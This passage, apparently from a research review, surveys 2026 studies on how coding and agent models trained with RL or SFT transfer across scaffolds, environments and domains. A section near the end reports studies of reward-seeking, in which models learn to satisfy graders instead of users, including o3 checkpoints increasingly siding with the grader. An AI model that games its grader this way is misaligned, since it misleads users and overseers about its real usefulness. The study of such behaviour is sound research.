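The model trained with reinforcement learning has its biggest lead over the SFT model on MATH, but most of that lead disappears when the grader also accepts boxed answers. On BigCodeBench-Hard, it scored the same as before training and leads only because SFT lowered the score. Its largest real gains are on CRUXEval. SFT produced most of those gains too, so they probably came from practice at reasoning about code, regardless of the training method.

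Wei and colleagues conclude that SFT lowered performance on average. If the five kinds of task count equally, SFT lowers the average by 1.3 points with strict marking of MATH but raises it by 0.7 with lenient marking. Reinforcement learning raises it by 5.4 points with strict marking and 3.8 with lenient marking. The on-policy explanation would also predict the small losses from SFT, since Llama had written much of the text it imitated.

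Format also accounts for much of the improvement in repair itself. When Wei and colleagues supplied the files that needed changing, the original model wrote a correctly formatted edit for only 12.2 percent of issues and fixed 5.4 percent. The model trained with reinforcement learning wrote one for 95.6 percent and fixed 34.8 percent. Among issues with correctly formatted edits, the original model fixed 44 percent and the trained model 36 percent. The original model may have got the format right mostly on easy issues, so its higher rate does not show that it was better at repair, but it could clearly fix more bugs than its overall score suggested.

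### From fixing bugs to writing tests

Coding agents that can fix a bug cannot reliably write a test that exposes it, though human programmers usually can. *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on different collections of agent trajectories. Three of the collections (SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith) contain only issue-fixing trajectories. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version solved.

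| Training data | Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Writing tests (SWT-Bench Verified) | Building libraries (Commit-0 Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| Hybrid-Gym | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

Training on two of the three issue-fixing collections cut the test-writing score by more than half. Training on each of the three improved library-building, but only by 1.2 to 4.0 points, compared with 13.6 to 33.2 points on issue-fixing. Issue-fixing itself may not be what lowered the test-writing scores, because the collections differ in size, from 491 to 5,016 trajectories, and in teacher quality, and SWE-smith slightly improved test-writing.

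Xie and colleagues looked for what the tasks have in common by having a language model sort the actions in successful trajectories into five components: reasoning, exploring the repository, running existing code, writing the solution and verifying it. The mix was similar across the three kinds of task, and exploration was the largest component. Reasoning, exploration and writing the solution made up about 70 percent of actions, and an agent can practise all three without a working installation of the project.

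From this they derived three conditions for a useful training task. It should end in the same kind of output as the target task (here, edits to files), include a real search through a repository, and require substantial reasoning. They then built four such tasks that are easy to set up. In one, the agent reads a description of a function, finds the function among thousands of others, and writes a comment there. In the others, it locates the code behind an issue, finds everything a given function calls, or rewrites a function whose body is missing.

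SFT on 4,470 trajectories of these tasks raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 25.4 points on fixing issues, 7.9 on writing tests and 5.1 on building libraries, although the training included none of the three. Some of the gain came from basic competence as an agent. The share of SWE-bench attempts in which the model got stuck repeating the same action fell from 29 to 2 percent, and the share of its patches that changed the right file rose from 46 to 75 percent.

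Xie and colleagues tested the conditions by removing them one at a time. When the agent described its plan in a message instead of writing it into a file, the benefit for issue-fixing collapsed. Training on self-contained programming problems also transferred poorly, even when the problems were placed in a dummy repository with the same tools. The same number of trajectories helped more when they came from 500 repositories than from seven. Training on the repositories used in the test brought no extra benefit, which is evidence against the gains coming from memorised project details. These checks used only 50 easy SWE-bench issues, so they can detect large drops but not small differences.

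### One pass through 1,700 expert-built tasks

The broadest gains from training on software tasks come from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They started from Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open-weight model that its developer, Moonshot AI, had already specialised for programming. They gave it about one epoch (one pass through the data) of reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 ask for a change to a repository and 700 for a result in a command-line environment. The reward for an attempt is

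R = (share of the requested checks passed) × (1 if every existing test still passes, otherwise 0).

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but breaks even one existing test earns nothing. A task is wasted when every attempt at it gets the same reward, and partial credit makes this less common. With a pass-or-fail reward and eight attempts that each have a 10 percent chance of success, it would happen 43 percent of the time.

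| Benchmark | Scaffold | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-swe-agent | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-swe-agent | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-swe-agent | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
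| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Each score comes from a single run, except for a public baseline that averages three runs. Three of the six intervals include zero, but the gains taken together are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), even when Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, which share most of their tasks, are counted as one benchmark.

Mehta and colleagues checked for leakage and found no overlap between the training tasks and the benchmarks. They had also collected the training tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out. To avoid fitting the model to the tests, they chose the final checkpoint in advance and tuned no settings on the benchmarks. Two of the baselines are public scores rather than their own runs. For DeepSWE, using the public score makes the gain look smaller, because the original model scored only 26.5 in their own run. They had no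 baseline run of their own for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Training used a simple loop based on mini-swe-agent, a scaffold in which the model works through a command line. It did not use Terminus 2 or Claude Code, yet the gains under them were among the largest. But the original model already scored 67.4 percent under Terminus 2, so it must have known how to use that scaffold. The training only had to preserve that ability, which is easier than teaching a model to use an unfamiliar scaffold.

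All three researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and supplied the 1,700 tasks from its own collections. The company benefits if customers believe that a small set of expert-built tasks improves a model broadly. The experiment did not compare these tasks with 1,700 collected automatically from GitHub, so it cannot show that the experts' work caused the improvement.

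Mehta and colleagues think the model learned to finish its work, rather than learning new facts about programming. The original model failed 83 attempts on DeepSWE, but 59 percent of those attempts passed at least 80 percent of the tests for the requested feature. In one, the model built nearly everything in a 20-item specification but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put both functions in the specified place. It also took fewer steps on DeepSWE, a median of 98 compared with 150, so it was not simply working for longer.

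Such near-misses suggest that training elicited an ability the model already had. A model that overlooks one requirement in twenty will sometimes overlook none, and might solve many of these tasks given more attempts. A pass@k comparison would test this, but the study reports only pass@1. The comparison of trajectories also concentrates on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved, where the trained model is bound to look more careful.

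### From office work to software

Two papers published by the same company two months earlier describe transfer between less similar domains. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web searches. They first used SFT on 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6, then reinforcement learning. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9 to 47.7, a difference of only two or three tasks.

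The trained model solved about 42 more of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks than the original did. The companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), reports 77 tasks that only the trained model solved, so there must be about 35 that only the original solved. A split of 77 to 35 is very unlikely to arise by chance, though a second training run might have given a different result.

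Ritchie and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits that any long task needs, such as keeping the overall goal in view and checking the result. The clearest sign is that the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3 percent of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, compared with 37.5 percent for the original model. The trained model's patches also added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. In a spreadsheet task, the original model noted that its conversion rates exceeded 100 percent but carried on, while the trained model worked out which column to divide by which.

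The office tasks were closer to software repair than the title suggests, because they included command-line work, which coding agents also use to explore and test a repository. Kimi K2.6, the teacher in the SFT stage, may also have contributed to the gain by passing on its careful working habits, in which case the long office tasks would matter less than the teacher. Testing the model after SFT alone would help separate the teacher's effect from that of the office tasks. Training another copy on an equal amount of software work would show how the gain from office tasks compares with the gain from training on software directly.

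### Tied to the training scaffold

*Orchard* is an open-source system for training agents, built by Microsoft Research and two universities. In the paper describing it, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing only the scaffold. They collected 12,000 successful repairs by one teacher model under mini-swe-agent and 12,000 under OpenHands, a fuller scaffold with more tools. They trained a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on each set with SFT, then tested both copies under both scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified.

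| Scaffold in training | Tested under mini-swe-agent | Tested under OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9 | 19.0 |
| OpenHands | 28.0 | 53.5 |

The untrained model scored 22.0 under OpenHands, so training on twelve thousand successful repairs from the other scaffold brought no measurable benefit there, even though the issues, programming language and tests were the same. There is no untrained score for the opposite direction, so the 28.0 could be a gain or a loss.

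Peng and colleagues found similar failures in models released by other groups. Scale-SWE, which scores 64.0 under OpenHands, wrote malformed tool calls under the other two scaffolds they tried, so it had no valid score on either. OpenSWE-32B fell from 62.4 to 54.9 under mini-swe-agent and to 3.6 under Kimi-CLI, Moonshot's command-line scaffold. Peng and colleagues list OpenHands as this model's home scaffold in one place and SWE-agent in another, so the size of the first drop is less certain than that of the second.

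Their own model learned from 107,185 trajectories, about 11 percent of them from OpenHands and the rest from mini-swe-agent.

| Test | Scaffold | Orchard's model | OpenSWE-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-swe-agent | 64.3 | 54.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Kimi-CLI | 45.0 | 3.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | mini-swe-agent | 51.0 | 28.7 |
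| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Kimi-CLI | 20.1 | 0.0 |

Kimi-CLI was the only scaffold new to Orchard's model, which scored 19 points below its best result when using it. The Terminal-Bench test changed both the scaffold and the task. Without a score for the untrained model, the 20.1 percent on that test could reflect transfer or an ability the model already had.

The evidence for transfer between programming languages is better. The training tasks came mainly from Python projects, while SWE-bench Multilingual uses issues from projects in other languages. An earlier version of the model, trained on only 512 trajectories, scored 22.0 on this benchmark, and the full version scored 51.0. Training on Python repairs apparently helped with other languages much more than training in one scaffold helped in another.

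Further reinforcement learning did not always widen these gains. Starting from the lightly trained version, it added 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on Multilingual. Starting from the full version, it added 3.2 points on Verified, but the Multilingual score fell slightly. Peng and colleagues suggest that heavy SFT makes a model's behaviour less varied, so reinforcement learning then improves it on familiar tasks but makes it worse on others. The evidence for this comes from two runs, and the 6.7-point gain on Multilingual's 300 tasks could still be chance.

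### How a score can fall while the skill remains

A model trained in mini-swe-agent scores 57.9 in one scaffold and 19.0 in the other with the same weights, so its bug-fixing skills are still present in the second test. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained in many scaffolds to avoid this problem, lists three reasons such skills can go unused. The model may write its actions in a format that the new scaffold cannot read. It may depend on seeing its work history in a particular order. Or it may rely on the old scaffold's prompts for when to reflect and when to stop, and fail to plan without them.

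Small errors of this kind add up over a long task. Orchard's trajectories average 47.5 turns. If 2 percent of a model's actions were unreadable in a new scaffold, and one such action ruined the attempt, the model would have a 38 percent chance (0.98^47.5) of getting through 47.5 turns. That would cut a score of 57.9 to 22, even if the model understood every bug as well as before. Many scaffolds return an error message and let the model try again, so the real error rate behind such a fall is probably higher.

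Two results support this account. In the first, Xie and colleagues trained a model on trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns. The trained model learned to write turns containing only reasoning, stopped calling tools, and got worse at fixing issues. When Xie and colleagues joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it, the same trajectories became useful training data.

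The other comes from comparing two of Orchard's scores. The model trained on 12,000 OpenHands repairs scored 53.5 under OpenHands. Orchard's full model, trained on a similar number of OpenHands trajectories plus about 95,000 from mini-swe-agent, scored 62.1. The mini-swe-agent training seems to have helped under OpenHands when the model was also trained on OpenHands trajectories. However, the full model's data also included more issues and a second teacher, so the comparison isn't controlled and the evidence is only suggestive.

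Unreadable actions don't explain every drop in performance, since OpenSWE-32B still produced valid actions under Kimi-CLI and solved almost nothing. Sometimes a model's performance also depends partly on its scaffold, and it loses that help when it is used with a different one. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that improves a 9-billion-parameter model and its scaffold together during reinforcement learning. The model kept its gains without the written repair advice it had received in training, so it had apparently absorbed the advice. But removing the tools that had been developed alongside it lowered its score by up to 7.7 points.

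Training across several scaffolds reduces but does not eliminate a model's dependence on its training scaffold. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on repairs made under several related scaffolds. The model still outscored the comparison models under Claude Code and another outside scaffold, but it scored lower under both than under the one it had trained in.

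## Agents trained in a single environment

Coding agents often became much worse at fixing the same bugs when researchers changed only the scaffold. A harder test is to change the whole environment, including the goals, actions and feedback. Two studies from 2026 trained agents in one simulated environment at a time and tested them in others. One found small average gains, and the other found losses in almost every new environment.

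### Five environments, one at a time

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used five environments in which the agent reads text and replies with an action.

| Environment | What the agent does | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Finds a product that matches a request | Search, click | Partial credit |
| SearchQA | Answers questions using a search engine | Search, answer | All or nothing |
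| TextCraft | Crafts items from the game Minecraft | Get, craft, check inventory | All or nothing |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores | Go to, open, take, heat, clean and others | All or nothing |
| BabyAI | Moves around a grid and handles objects | Turn, move, pick up, drop and others | Partial credit |

They used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each environment, and did the same with the 3B version. The table shows the change in the 7B model's score, in points, with in-domain changes in bold.

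| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Fifteen of the 20 out-of-domain scores rose, but 62 percent of the net gain came on BabyAI. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average out-of-domain gain falls to 1.7 points. Transfer between tasks in the same environment was much stronger. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the 7B model's score on the harder ones by 60.1 points.

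The clearest case of a shared procedure is the transfer from SearchQA to WebShop. In one WebShop example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got a page of irrelevant products. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and picked the right item. The 3B model also improved by 7.7 points on WebShop after training on SearchQA. Training on WebShop helped less on SearchQA, where both models gained about 2 points.

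Performance on ALFWorld and SearchQA was the hardest to improve by training in other environments. Xi and colleagues suggest that the strict rules and sparse feedback of these two environments are the cause. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives an agent no hint about what to try instead.

The largest loss, from BabyAI to WebShop, is harder to explain. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at each step. But the 3B model had the same list in training, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The direction of transfer differed between the two model sizes in six of the 20 pairs, so the two environments alone cannot explain those cases.

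### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues then trained each 7B model in a second environment, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The models mostly kept their first skill, with scores in the first environment falling by an average of 2.0 points. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. WebShop scores never fell by more than 1.4 points.

Skills the model had not been trained on directly were more easily lost in later training. The model trained in ALFWorld scored 72.9 in BabyAI, but further training in WebShop cut this to 49.7, well below the untrained model's 67.0. The same WebShop training lowered its ALFWorld score by only 4.3 points.

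If the first environment taught general skills, it might also help a model master the second. In 15 of the 20 pairs that Xi and colleagues tested, however, a model trained in both environments in sequence scored lower in the second than a model trained only there. Over all 20 pairs, it scored an average of 2.3 points lower, although Xi and colleagues report that sequential training matched or exceeded training in the second environment alone. Earlier training may still have made learning faster, since final scores do not measure learning speed.

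The same experiment gives a small test of whether variety improves transfer. The 7B model gained an average of 3.4 points in unseen environments after training in one environment, and 3.8 after training in two. The comparison is balanced because each environment serves as an unseen test equally often in both averages. The difference is small, and the extra training that the two-environment models received may account for some of it.

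The choice and order of environments mattered more. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised scores in the three unseen environments by an average of 15.1 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 4.9. Training in BabyAI before SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order did.

### When training elsewhere mostly causes losses

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) also used WebShop and ALFWorld. They added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory for multi-step experiments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment for 150 steps and tested it in the others, averaging the results over three runs.

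Llama's initial success rates in WebShop and SciWorld were too close to zero to show a loss, so Liu and colleagues prepared two starting models. They trained the first with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second also had supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on Llama-based trajectories from ALFWorld and WebShop.

Sixteen of the 18 out-of-domain scores ended below those of the starting model. This seems to contradict the gains that Xi and colleagues found, even for the same pair of environments. Training in ALFWorld raised WebShop scores by 5.7 points for the 7B Qwen model and lowered them by 7.8 points for the second Llama model. Earlier training may explain part of the difference, because the Llama model had already practised in WebShop and could lose what it had learned there, while the Qwen model had not and could still pick up basic agent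 skills. The model families also differ, so the cause remains uncertain.

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that go with smaller losses and settled on two. *State information richness* is how much information the agent has to read at each step, which they measured by the average number of characters in a state. *Planning complexity* is how hard it is to put together a long plan. They measured it by the average length of an attempt, counting every failed attempt as the maximum of 50 steps. The table gives results for the second starting model.

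| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | In-domain change | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training in SciWorld and Sokoban, which have long attempts and fairly rich states, did the least harm. WebShop has rich states but shorter attempts, and ALFWorld has long attempts but sparse states. Realism did not matter much. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved more of the model's performance in SciWorld than training in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld's household chores resemble SciWorld's tasks.

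Four environments are too few to establish that two properties predict transfer, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. Their measure of planning complexity also partly reflects how often the model fails. The starting model failed about 86 percent of Sokoban tasks, so failures alone would contribute about 43 of the 44 steps. An environment could score high because its tasks need long plans or because this model is bad at them for another reason.

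In the table, the model that learned most in its own environment also lost most elsewhere, so the amount learned could be a simpler explanation for the losses. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained for longer in the two better environments, Sokoban and SciWorld. Sokoban's in-domain gain rose to 68.4 points and its average loss elsewhere to 4.7. SciWorld's gain rose to 41.8 and its loss to 4.0. More learning brought more loss, but Sokoban now had a larger in-domain gain than ALFWorld and still caused a smaller loss elsewhere, so the amount learned is only part of the explanation.

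### Three ways to reduce the losses

Planning complexity is hard to change without changing the task, so Liu and colleagues varied only richness. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as a remark in a household task that the wall is painted blue. The goal, the valid actions and the reward stayed the same.

Over 15 out-of-domain tests, this raised the average score by 2.8 points compared with ordinary training. The largest improvement was 9.8 points, in WebShop after training in Sokoban. In-domain scores changed little. (The percentage improvements that Liu and colleagues print for the first starting model do not follow from their formula, so these figures use the scores themselves.)

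The extra text reduced the average loss from 6.8 points to 4.0, and only one of the 15 scores ended above that of the starting model. It therefore helps protect existing abilities, but there is little sign that it adds new ones. Why it works is uncertain. Agents may have learned to ignore distractions, as Liu and colleagues suggest. But one of their proposed additions is a household monitor that displays a WebShop page. A model trained that way would see text from a test environment, and that exposure could itself improve its performance.

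They also compared agents that reasoned before each action with agents that acted immediately. In the training environment, acting immediately sometimes worked better. The first starting model gained 51.2 points in ALFWorld without reasoning and 47.2 with it. Outside the training environment, reasoning usually helped, sometimes by a lot. After training in ALFWorld, the second model scored 30.5 in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0 without. The agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so some of the difference may come from the test conditions rather than from what the agents learned.

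Preparing the model with SFT reduced its losses in an environment the SFT data covered but increased them in one the data left out. Training in Sokoban cut the WebShop score by 56 percent for the first starting model but by only 11 percent for the second, whose SFT data had included WebShop but not Sokoban. Training in WebShop lowered the second model's Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.0, while the first model's score barely changed.

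### More tasks or more environments

None of these remedies gives the agent a new set of rules to learn. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper, argue that agents need exactly that. They define an environment as

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y),

where S is the set of possible states, A the available actions, T the rules by which actions change the state, O the possible observations, Ω the rule that decides what the agent observes, and Y the feedback. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting position and a test of success. Developers can collect more attempts at one task, write more tasks for one environment, or build more environments.

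Zhang and colleagues hold that more tasks cannot replace more environments because all tasks in one environment share the same rules. For example, if an environment always provides a list of valid actions, the habit of choosing from that list works in every task. Training therefore does not weaken the habit, and the agent's scores do not reveal it. The agent can learn to act without the list only in an environment that does not provide one.

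The results from Xi and colleagues fit the first half of this argument, since transfer was large from easy to hard tasks within WebShop but small between environments. The number of training tasks had no clear relation to transfer. Training on TextCraft, which had 444 tasks, gave the 7B model its best average transfer, ahead of SearchQA with 4,000, but gave the 3B model its worst. The 0.4-point improvement from one environment to two gives little support to the second half of the argument, that more environments would help, though two may be too few.

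A much larger collection appears in Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*. Their method generates environments from mathematical problems. A program first draws a problem, such as how much stock a shop should order each week, and calculates the best possible result. A language model then turns the problem into a story with at least ten tools, through which the agent has to find out the hidden quantities and make its decisions. The reward is

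r = (u − u₀) / (u* − u₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where u is the agent's result, u* the best possible result and u₀ the result of a fixed default strategy. If the default strategy earns 100 and the best possible result is 200, an agent that earns 170 gets a reward of 0.7.

Shen and colleagues produced 3,300 environments this way, at 1 to 3 cents each. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on three problem families, then tested it on eleven families and on outside benchmarks.

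| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| New environments from the three training families | +0.56 |
| Near: other kinds of optimization problem | +0.63 |
| Far: different decision structures, or limits on gathering information | +0.24 and +0.16 in two groups |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), ten selected parts | +2.84 points out of 100 |

The first three rows use a scale from 0 to 1, so a gain of 0.56 is 56 points out of 100. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, and the average over the selected parts rose from 61.25 to 64.08. The gain shrinks by more than half from near to far families and is much smaller still on BFCL, although BFCL had a higher starting score and so less room to improve.

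The gain was even larger on the near families than on the training families, which suggests that the near families are very close to what the model had practised. Their mathematics is different, but the model hardly needed to learn it. On five optimization families, the untrained model scored 0.962 when it received the whole problem in writing, but only 0.231 when it had to act through tools, even with all the quantities revealed at the start. Training raised the tool-use score to 0.875.

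The model lacked the ability to carry a plan through a changing situation. In one task, it had to divide a budget over seven periods. Before training, it looked for the best choice one period at a time and had spent 27 of its 29 units after three periods. After training, it planned all seven together and got the top score. That habit would help in any of these families. Shen and colleagues think that training mainly elicited it, since the model's word choices had shifted only modestly.

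The most striking result outside the training environment comes from a simulated year of running online shops. Over five runs, the model's average final balance rose from 54,294 before training to 182,844 after it. One of the original model's runs ended in bankruptcy, but none of the trained model's runs did. This is useful transfer to a much longer task, though not a very distant one, because running a shop, like the training environment, involves stock, limited money and decisions with delayed effects. Several of the researchers behind this result also built the shop benchmark.

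The gains depended on how similar the test family was to the training families. The count of 3,300 environments does not capture that similarity, even though all of them add to the variety that Zhang and colleagues want if their tools or hidden rules differ. The main comparison is between a trained and an untrained model, so it cannot separate the effect of variety from that of training. A direct test would train models on one, three and ten families, with the same number of attempts for each model, then compare them on families that none of them had seen.

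### What varied training may favour

More varied training could also change which habits a model learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring what makes particular traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

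The argument depends on how much practice each strategy gets. In an invented example, a model can learn tricks that each work in only one environment or a general strategy that works in all of them. Training runs for 1,000 updates, and each update that rewards a strategy multiplies its weight (how strongly the model favours it) by 1.01. Each trick starts with a weight of 0.01 and the general strategy with 0.0001, so the model is initially much more likely to use a trick.

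| Environments | Updates per trick | Final weight of a trick | Updates for the general strategy | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 210 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.011 | 1,000 | 2.1 |

The trick keeps its hundredfold lead when there is one environment, but with 100 environments each trick is practiced too rarely to grow, and the general strategy ends up about 190 times as strong. The example assumes that tricks do not carry over between environments and that both kinds of strategy earn equal rewards. If the general strategy worked less well or was harder to learn, it would take more environments for it to overtake the tricks.

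Checking results and planning ahead are general strategies of this kind, which is the reason for optimism about varied training. *Reward-seeking* is another. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whether or not it is what the user wants. Every reinforcement learning environment has some source of reward, so this strategy can work in all of them. *Physics of RL* had earlier made a similar prediction using a mathematical toy model, in which reward-seeking could dominate if there was enough variety, even when it started out very rare.

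The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes how a trait such as reward-seeking spreads during training. If s is 1 for answers that show a trait and 0 for others, then in the simplest case

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, s),

where w is the factor by which an update changes an answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, measured over the model's answers before the update. Suppose 20 percent of answers show the trait, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.5 on average. The covariance is 0.2 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.1, and the trait's frequency rises to 30 percent. If no answers show the trait, the covariance is zero and nothing changes.

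*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to small language models trained with GRPO. The models were given a trait that tended to accompany good answers but earned no reward itself, and the equation closely tracked how the trait's frequency changed. Apollo Research also reports checking its own framework on several training pipelines. These checks support the account of how traits spread, but testing the prediction about variety requires comparing equally large training runs that differ in the number of environments.

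Experiments on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking at all have given conflicting results. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but did not find it. Both experiments compare more training with less, so neither tests the effect of variety.

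Reward-seeking also makes transfer harder to measure. Benchmarks have graders too, so a model that gets better at guessing what graders reward could score higher in an unfamiliar environment without becoming more useful there. To distinguish this from better planning, researchers would need tasks in which satisfying the grader and doing what the user asked require different actions.

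## Distilling agent scaffolds and multi-agent debate into one model

A scaffold built for one kind of work contains know-how in its tools, checklists and rules that block common mistakes. In 2026 several groups trained this know-how into a model's weights and then removed the scaffold. Another group did the same with debates, in which several copies of a model read and revise one another's answers. If the trained model learns general working habits this way, it should also improve at tasks that the scaffold or debates didn't cover.

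### From a specialised scaffold to plain commands

*Harness-Zero*, by Ye and colleagues, covers three domains: editing real spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), carrying out tasks across simulated apps (AppWorld), and naming the starting molecules for a chemical product (USPTO). For each domain, a coding agent studied the failures of the student model, Qwen3.5-9B, and over three rounds wrote a specialised scaffold with tools, advice and automatic checks.

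The student later has to work in a minimal scaffold whose only tool runs a command, so it cannot simply copy what a model did in the specialised scaffold. When Ye and colleagues tried such copying in chemistry, using trajectories from the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the student kept calling tools that were no longer available, and its success rate fell from 12 to 3 percent.

They therefore kept the student in the minimal scaffold and had GPT-5.6 Sol review each step before it ran. The reviewer had private notes adapted from the specialised scaffold, but no access to the answers. It either left the step unchanged or replaced it with the smallest correction that the student could have written itself.

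For example, many spreadsheet tasks include a few cells already filled in as examples. The specialised scaffold compares the file before and after, and stops the student from finishing if an example has changed. The reviewer cannot run this comparison privately, so if the student tries to finish without it, the reviewer replaces the final message with a command that runs it. Both the command and its result become part of the trajectory. Supervised fine-tuning on such trajectories teaches the student to run the check unprompted.

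The training data consisted of 1,269 trajectories: 487 for spreadsheets, 282 for AppWorld and 500 for chemistry. Ye and colleagues then removed the specialised scaffold, the notes and the reviewer, and tested on new tasks from the same three domains. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Scaffold in the test | SpreadsheetBench | AppWorld | USPTO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
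| Untrained | Minimal | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained | Specialised | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Three specialists | Minimal | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| One model trained on all three | Minimal | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

The 21.0-point gain is an average across three separate models, each trained and tested in one domain. The single model trained on all the trajectories gained 12.5 points on average. Its lead over the spreadsheet specialist could easily be chance, because the specialist scored 44, 43 and 49 in three training runs. In the other two domains, it trailed the specialists by 19.6 and 9.0 points, even though its training data included all of theirs. Adding other domains apparently hurt performance there more than it helped. Ye and colleagues expect more data and a better mixture to narrow the gap.

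### What withdrawing the scaffold can show

A student might do well after training only because its scaffold still guides it. The survey of agent distillation by Luo and colleagues describes the obvious check, which is to withdraw the resource at test time and see whether the model still chooses suitable actions. The result is easiest to read as a share of what the scaffold was worth:

share retained = (T − U) / (S − U),

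where U is the untrained model's score without the scaffold, S is its score with the scaffold, and T is the trained model's score without it. A student that had absorbed nothing would get 0. The chemistry specialist retained (30 − 12) / (38 − 12), or 69 percent. Over the three domains the average scores give 114 percent.

A share above 100 percent means that training added something beyond what the scaffold had supplied, as happened on AppWorld. Ye and colleagues also trained the student on its own successful attempts, without a reviewer or a specialised scaffold. This raised its AppWorld score from 26.8 to 50.0, above the 48.2 that the untrained model reached with the specialised scaffold. The self-trained student had more successes to learn from (497 against 282), but most of the AppWorld gain evidently did not need the scaffold's guidance. The guidance mattered much more on spreadsheets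 and chemistry, where self-training added 0 points and 2 points respectively.

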